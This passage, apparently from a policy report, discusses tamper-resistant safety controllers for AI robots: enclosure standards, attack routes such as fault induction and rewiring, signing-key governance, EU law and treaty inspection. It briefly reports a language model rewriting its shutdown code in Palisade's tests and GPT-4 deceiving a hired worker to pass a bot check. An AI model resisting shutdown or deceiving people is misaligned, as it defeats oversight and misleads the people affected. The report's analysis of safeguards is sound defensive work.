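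| 4 | A tamper response covering the entire enclosure, built-in protection against abnormal conditions, and protection against deliberately induced faults |

At level 3, a switch under the lid could provide the tamper response, but someone might avoid it by drilling through the side. Level 4 protects against this. NIST's examples of places where people might use these devices are a guarded facility, an office and "a completely unprotected location". A household robot would be in the third kind of place whenever its owner tried to break into it.

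Companies have sold devices with the top rating, level 4, for decades, mainly as cards that protect keys in servers. IBM's 4758 was the first to reach that level, under an earlier version of the standard. According to Tech Monitor, IBM said the card erased its sensitive information if it detected penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines.

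The standard requires a device to erase its secrets after tampering but does not require it to stop a motor, so a highly rated device may not make a good safety controller. NIST also warns that meeting the standard is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

### How protected chips have failed

*Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note* (1996), by the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn, describes successful attacks on smartcards and other security chips, including a processor that a government agency had called the most secure one generally available. Anderson and Kuhn concluded that designers should be wary of relying on tamper resistance and should plan for its failure.

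Fault induction is one of several known weaknesses that still matter. *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (ISO/IEC, 2012) defines it as changing how hardware behaves with brief voltage changes, radiation, lasers or disturbances to its clock, the regular pulse that times a processor's steps. If an attacker does this while a robot checks a signature during secure boot, the robot may accept software it should reject. Chip designers can make the attack harder by repeating important checks and comparing the results.

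Other failures need no such disturbance. Makers have left debug ports open, which gave intruders direct access. Someone can also alter a device before it reaches its owner. Staat and colleagues cite altered payment terminals that copied customers' card details and PINs. They also cite leaked documents suggesting that the US National Security Agency could intercept equipment in transit and add backdoors. A mesh could detect such an alteration only if the maker had sealed the enclosure before it happened.

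An attacker can also practise on spare copies. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) notes that attackers often have more than one copy of a chip, and cites a successful attack on a security chip with strong tamper resistance. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and otherwise ruins the robot, someone who buys 20 identical robots has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. The attacker may then have learned enough to succeed more often.

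Petrie and Aarne judge from public research that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that a state could probably do it, at an unknown cost per device. They report that nobody has publicly broken the current level 4 devices from IBM and Private Machines, although an older IBM model was broken. This record is hard to interpret because manufacturers publish little about their designs, which leaves independent researchers less to examine. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists tamper-proof hardware as an unsolved problem, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) calls for more research on protection against well-resourced attackers.

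It is also harder to prove that an enclosure works than to prove that a small program does. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore suggest taking a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and attempting to break in to confirm that the tamper response works. If somebody had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is:

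1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A robot maker could do the same by testing the safety boxes before installing them, which would avoid destroying whole robots. But if only ten boxes were defective, the chance of sampling at least one would be about 1%.

NIST describes the goal of a security system as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A robot's safety box therefore does not always have to withstand an attack by a government laboratory. A steel box with a tamper switch under the lid might deter an owner who wants the arm to work slightly faster, but a criminal who could use the same attack on thousands of robots would have reason to spend far more.

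### Putting the box in a robot

Robots vibrate, bump into things and may spend ten years with someone who has every opportunity to open them, whereas a server card sits still indoors most of the time, often behind a locked door. Surve and colleagues note that humanoids work outside secured facilities, where people can walk up to them.

Heat and vibration make it harder to set the mesh's alarm threshold. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% for each degree Celsius, so warming a copper mesh from 20 to 60 degrees raises its resistance by about 16%. A complete break is easy to detect at any temperature because the current stops. Partial damage might change the resistance by only 2%, so the circuit has to measure the temperature and correct for it. Years of vibration could also crack the copper without any tampering.

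The electronics inside the box also produce heat, and cooling them may require openings in the enclosure. According to Petrie and Aarne, a single data-centre AI chip can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat. For air-cooled chips, they suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A robot's designer could avoid most of this problem by leaving the AI computer outside the box. A safety controller that compares speeds with limits needs so little power that its heat could escape through the walls.

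A small box also needs fewer repairs. If each part has a 2% chance of failing in a year, a box with three parts has about a 6% chance of needing repair, compared with 55% for a box with 40 parts. A technician cannot reseal a mesh, so the maker would probably replace the whole box when a part fails.

An enclosure with no faulty parts will still erase its keys if its battery runs out, which can happen when the robot is stored for too long. A monitoring circuit that draws 20 microamps can run for 50,000 hours, or just under six years, on a 1,000 milliamp-hour battery. A battery outside the enclosure is easier to replace, but the technician has to connect the new one before removing the old one.

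### Cables that leave the box

An intruder may be able to bypass the safety controller without opening the box. In a simple design, the controller enables the motor drives by applying 24 volts to a wire. Someone who cuts the wire and connects the drive's end to another 24-volt supply keeps the drive enabled permanently. The box does not respond because its mesh is still intact.

The same problem affects signals coming in, because a device spliced into the elbow sensor's cable can send the controller false readings.

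A maker could put the controller, the drives and the most important sensors inside one protected boundary. This is feasible for a small machine with its motors close together, but harder for a humanoid, which has joints from its ankles to its wrists. The alternative is to authenticate the messages between separate boxes. The controller could send each drive a permission every ten milliseconds, with a keyed authentication code and a number that increases each time. The drive would stop if it received no valid permission for 30 milliseconds. It would reject a forged message because the code would be wrong, and a replayed message because the number would be old. The sensors could protect their readings in the same way.

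Each drive and sensor would then hold a key, so each would need its own tamper protection. An owner could still replace the drive with an ordinary one. To prevent this, the maker could seal the drive, sensor and motor together in the joint, but the owner could replace the whole joint. Sealing the joints cannot stop an owner from buying different motors, but it makes the robot much harder to alter, since replacing every joint takes far more work than moving one wire.

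### Locks on nuclear weapons and AI chips

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep anyone without the right code from arming the weapon. Later versions limit the number of wrong guesses, and some weapons can also disable themselves if somebody tampers with them. Designers reportedly put the lock deep inside the weapon, so that bypassing it would mean taking much of the weapon apart. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well the design would work.

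The code lock also depends on the people who choose the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, a story that Tegmark and Omohundro repeat. The Air Force has denied using such a code. If Blair was right, anyone who knew about the zeros could have opened the lock even if it worked as designed.

A robot is harder to protect in this way than a nuclear weapon. Armed guards protect the weapon, and it spends nearly all its life unused, so a lock that keeps it inert does not interrupt any work. A robot has to move all day, often near people its maker knows nothing about. Its motors are also useful without the original controller.

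*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) to control how people use powerful AI chips. The design would seal each chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which could check how the chip is used and enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of AI models trained on it. If somebody tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the cryptographic keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

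The second processor can enforce its rules because it sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. In the strongest version, all data and instructions have to pass through it, much as a robot's commands would have to pass through a separate checker. Removing the processor's connection makes the chip useless because it no longer receives data, but a robot's motor needs only electricity and could still run without its checker.

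Petrie and colleagues briefly consider putting flexHEGs in military drones, so that a country could prove what limits it had programmed into them. They say it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody could swap out the chip during a conflict. A drone could pass every inspection in peacetime and then fly with a different computer. A sealed safety controller connected to ordinary motors has the same weakness, but an army would also have its own workshops to do the rewiring.

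| Design | Status | Response to tampering | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | In use | Can disable the weapon | A weapon needs repair |
| Level 4 security card | On sale | Erases its keys | Staff have to replace the card and restore the keys |
| FlexHEG | Proposed; a prototype measures a chip's power use | Erases its keys and may destroy the chip | The owner could lose an expensive chip |
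| Sealed safety controller in a robot | Proposed | Could erase its keys and stop the motors | The robot could fall, drop a load or trap somebody |

### When the alarm is false

Even a reliable sensor could produce mostly false alarms. If each of 10,000 robots had a box that gave a false alarm once in 100 years on average, the fleet would have about 100 false alarms a year. If ten owners a year tampered with their robots and the boxes detected them all, ten out of every 11 alarms would be false.

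A false alarm could cause a robot to injure a person it is lifting, whereas in a server card it would interrupt the computer's work. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy a chip after tampering. Capacitors could send an excessive voltage through it, tiny switches could permanently change its wiring, or a reactive material on its surface could burn it. Any of these might suit an AI chip that a government wanted to keep from a rival. In a household robot, burning a component near the battery, and possibly near a child, would create a new hazard, even though the alarm might be false and caused by a cracked track.

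Somebody could also trigger the response deliberately. Wilkins's kill box would erase the robot's AI if anything touched it, so a prankster could disable the robot just by touching the box. A mesh is harder to trigger by accident, but someone could still trigger it with a drill, or perhaps with a heater if the box also responded to high temperatures. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody could trigger it remotely, though a person standing next to the robot still could. This separation matters even more for robots, because otherwise a hacker could disable a whole fleet at once over the internet.

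The safest tamper response would handle the keys and the robot's movement separately. The box could erase its keys immediately, since an intruder might reach them within seconds. The drives could meanwhile carry out the same planned stop as when a robot loses its authorisation. They would need to store the stopping procedure themselves, because the box could no longer send them valid permissions.

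The robot would then stay still until a technician inspected it. The box could record which sensor triggered the alarm, to help the technician tell a drill hole from a dead battery. If the alarm was false, the maker could install a new box with new keys and return the robot to its owner. This would cost more than resetting the old box, but a reset function would give intruders another way to undo the tamper response.

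## Who may change the rules, and robots built without them

Unless a maker fixes a safety rule permanently, somebody can change it. If the person who holds the signing key is careless or dishonest, they may sign a dangerous rule, and the robot will accept it as it would a good one.

### Who holds the key

| Who can authorise changes | If somebody steals the key | If the holder closes or disappears | If the holder is the wrongdoer |
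|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The thief can weaken every robot that trusts the key | Nobody can correct the rules | Every customer's robot accepts the bad rules |
| Owner | The thief can change that owner's robots | The next owner may be locked out | Nobody else has to agree |
| Installer | The thief can change robots at every site the installer set up | The factory needs another installer whose key the robots accept | A factory's robots may run too fast to meet a production target |
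| Regulator | The thief can change robots across a whole country | Closure is unlikely, but approvals may be slow | A government can loosen the rules on its own robots |
| Any three of five keyholders | One or two stolen keys are not enough | The others can continue if three remain | Three holders have to conspire |

The manufacturer is usually chosen to hold the key that authorizes rule changes because it knows the design best. It could leave a copy with a trusted outside company in case it closes, although the key could then be stolen from either company. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt without such a plan, whoever buys its assets might acquire the key along with the patents.

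An installer knows the site better than the manufacturer does, but a factory may not have decided who is in charge of its robots. After Universal Robots disclosed the serious PolyScope 5 flaw in May 2026, Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) noted that production staff treat a robot as equipment, IT staff treat it as network traffic, and maintenance staff treat it as something to keep running. If nobody has clear authority to approve an update, the flaw may go unfixed for months.

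With a group, five organisations could each hold a key, and the robot would accept new rules only with valid signatures from at least three. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of stealing any given key in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that they obtain three or more is:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

If changing the rules requires signatures from three of five keyholders, and each key has a separate 1 in 100 chance of being stolen, the chance that a thief gets enough keys is about 1 in 100,000. With a single keyholder, it is 1 in 100. The group can also act quickly, because if each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, at least three are available about 99% of the time. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder, but at least one holder would be unreachable 41% of the time, which might delay a fix while a flaw was injuring people. These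 figures are too optimistic if the five holders use the same security software or answer to the same government, because one failure could then expose several keys.

The number of signatures required could also depend on the change. An owner might be able to lower a speed limit alone but need the maker's approval to raise it. A thief with the owner's key could then stop the robot but not make it faster. For some limits, however, a change in either direction can be dangerous. A weaker grip protects fingers, but it could make a robot drop the patient it is lifting.

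Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, suggest controlling how updates arrive as well as who approves them. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (2025), they consider a rule that robots may receive software only while standing still and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent updates from taking effect mid-movement and stop intruders from sending them by radio. It would not stop a thief who had the maker's key and could place files on the stations.

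Vermeer and colleagues also suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, should not build or download a robot's control software unless a person directly authorises it. In Palisade's tests, a language model with access to its shutdown code sometimes rewrote it. This is a good reason to keep the signing keys away from the robot's AI too.

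### The owner's objection

In an essay on Asimov's laws, the science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow proposes two of his own: computers should obey their owners, and it should always be legal to tell the truth about computers and their security. He argues that a computer that doesn't follow its owner's instructions could usually do so, but somebody has designed it to put a distant company's orders first.

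Repair is one of his main examples. Farmers who wanted their John Deere tractors fixed had to use authorised repairers or break a software lock, and the company could charge $230 for a simple call plus $130 an hour. A robot maker could restrict repairs in the same way by sealing a robot's joints and refusing to let anyone else pair a new elbow with the safety controller.

Doctorow is also concerned about security research. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts breaking locks on copyrighted works, including software. Doctorow puts the possible penalty for a first offence at five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. In 2015, he writes, security researchers told the US Copyright Office that they were keeping quiet about potentially lethal flaws in insulin pumps and cars. The United States has since exempted good-faith security research and many kinds of repair, but the exemptions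 come up for renewal every three years. Robots need this research too. Laflamme's work on Unitree's machines, for example, gave the company flaws to fix and warned the machines' owners.

The case for owner control is strongest when a lock mainly protects the maker's income, and weaker when it protects other people. A DVD player that plays foreign discs endangers nobody, but a robot without a speed limit could injure a visitor who had no say in removing it. Doctorow accepts that his laws could cause harm, but thinks machines built to control their owners would cause far more.

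A maker could answer much of the objection by locking only the safety controller, publishing its rules and letting owners change everything else. It could also sell joints and pairing tools to independent repairers. This would help owners and improve safety, since someone who can't get a robot's broken elbow joint replaced at a reasonable price has a motive to bypass the safety controller to keep the robot working.

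### What European law and the ISO standard require

The main European law on robot safety is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". A robot must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. It must also be able to keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. An inspector could use the log to find out that somebody loaded different safety software the week before an accident, but the log does not prevent such a change.

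The regulation also restricts robots that change their own behaviour. Neither the robot nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must also be able to record data about its software's safety decisions, and the maker must keep that data for a year. If a safety function relies on self-changing machine learning, it must go through one of the regulation's stricter approval procedures.

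None of this requires unchangeable rules. For robots with self-changing behaviour, the regulation requires that people be able to correct the machine "at all times" to keep it safe. A maker could still put a maximum speed in read-only memory, but would need another way to correct the robot if that speed turned out to be too high.

The regulation excludes weapons, machines designed for the military or police, and research machines used temporarily in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances covered by certain other EU laws on electrical products, so it may not apply to some home robots.

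The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Industry associations asked the European Commission to delay its cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the necessary technical standards will arrive too late for makers to use them. The associations estimate that compliance will cost more than one million euros per platform design, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay, arguing that companies that had failed to prepare would not do so with more time.

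As of December 2026, the January date stands. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation in July without postponing it. The amendment requires the Commission to write the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028, rather than having them apply to machines directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should therefore not need separate assessments under the two laws, although much depends on what the Commission writes.

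The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products that contain software. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A maker that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

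The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to ensure that security updates can fix flaws in their products, which again favours replaceable software over permanent rules. They will also have to protect programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised. This gives the user more authority than the Machinery Regulation does. The Regulation requires the maker to prevent a dangerously high speed limit even if a factory's manager approves it.

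The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, including a threat assessment, for cases where an intrusion could affect safety. The standard does not require unchangeable rules, and installers still have to set speeds and safety planes for each site. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, so a maker can usually choose another way to meet its legal duties.

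### Harm that the safeguard does not reach

A person who builds a robot for their own use can also be a manufacturer under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, and authorities can act against dangerous machines. But they have to find the robot first, and someone assembling one in a garage from ordinary motors and downloaded software doesn't need to tell anyone.

Vermeer and colleagues expect the same difficulty with outright bans. Malicious builders can ignore a ban, legitimate companies can follow its wording while defeating its purpose, and there may be too many robots for inspectors to check. They therefore recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. A limit set by weak motors is also harder to bypass than a safety controller, because removing the controller does not make the motors stronger.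 However, restricting a robot's abilities makes it less useful and again depends on the builder's cooperation.

A safety rule built into one robot's hardware does not apply when the robot's AI model runs on a different robot. Google DeepMind's action model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within hours, so someone could take a model from a robot with a speed limit and run it on a robot without one. A company could encrypt its model so that it runs only on computers attached to an approved safety controller, but this would not help with models that anyone can download, or if someone had already stolen an unencrypted copy.

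An AI can also cause harm without moving its own robot, and a speed limit would not prevent this. It might tell a resident to take the wrong dose of medicine, or send a command to a connected door lock. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model claimed to have a vision impairment and so persuaded a hired worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots.

A separate checker also might not recognise one robot's part in a larger plan, such as the poisoned milk in Clarke's example. To catch that plan, somebody would have to compare the instructions given to both robots.

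Vanderelst and Winfield concluded from their experiments with the Nao robots that preventing misuse is "beyond the scope of engineering" and needs rules backed by legislation. They argued that responsibility for a robot's behaviour must always lie with people. The example of the garage builder supports their view that engineering alone is not enough. A determined criminal can ignore legislation too, but it can apply to people whom a circuit cannot stop, such as companies that sell robots to customers they know to be dangerous.

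### The pledge against armed robots

In October 2022, six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans when possible and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing.

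The pledge has not kept weapons off robot dogs. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed one carrying an automatic rifle during a military exercise in Cambodia. It resembled a Unitree model, though Unitree has said it does not sell to the military. A maker can keep such a promise and still lose control of a robot once a customer resells it. The pledge also binds only the companies that signed it. Throwflame, a US company that had not signed, began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back that same year.

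Work on technical features continues. Glaser and colleagues, who designed the Asimov Box, say they have a long-standing partnership with Boston Dynamics and that the company has been working on a policy against weaponisation. A conventional safety controller would do little to prevent weaponisation, because a robot dog can carry a rifle without exceeding any speed or force limit. A checker would have to recognise the weapon or block the command to fire, but the owner could disguise the weapon or send the command by a separate radio.

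Vermeer and colleagues recommend a legal ban on producing and selling armed, general-purpose robots controlled by AGI for any civilian use. Unlike the pledge, a ban would bind every company in the country that passed it, but armies could still use such robots.

### Treaties and inspectors

Del Monte, who proposed the Asimov chip, expected some countries to refuse to install it. In his interview with Faggella, he called for treaties on autonomous weapons, like those on nuclear and biological weapons, before anyone uses them. He also suggested that a country attacked with autonomous weapons should respond in proportion, in the hope that the threat would deter an attack.

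In one of Del Monte's two examples, international inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The other, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. A treaty requiring safety controllers in robots would be easier to trust if inspectors could tell a restricted robot from an unrestricted one.

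In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect whether countries can agree to control it: how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. In their presentation, Glaser and colleagues call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for cooperation.

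Humanoid robots could easily end up there. A restricted humanoid and an unrestricted one may look identical and differ only in a file or a single wire. The same model might carry boxes in a car factory and ammunition in an army depot. Inspectors would have to enter both places to check the robots, and neither the car company nor the army would want them to look around.

Hardware could make the difference easier to detect. Each robot could have a sealed safety controller that sends inspectors signed evidence of its rules. The inspectors would receive only a yes or no, as with the instrument that identifies nuclear warheads without revealing their design, so the robot's cameras and AI model could remain secret. Inspectors would still have to examine the wiring, because an intact controller might no longer be connected to the motors.

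An inspection also shows only the robot's condition on that day. Suppose an army has 1,000 inspected robots and a technician needs two hours to bypass the safety controller in each. Fifty technicians working 40 hours a week could alter them all in a week, so inspectors who came monthly might not discover the change until the robots were in use.
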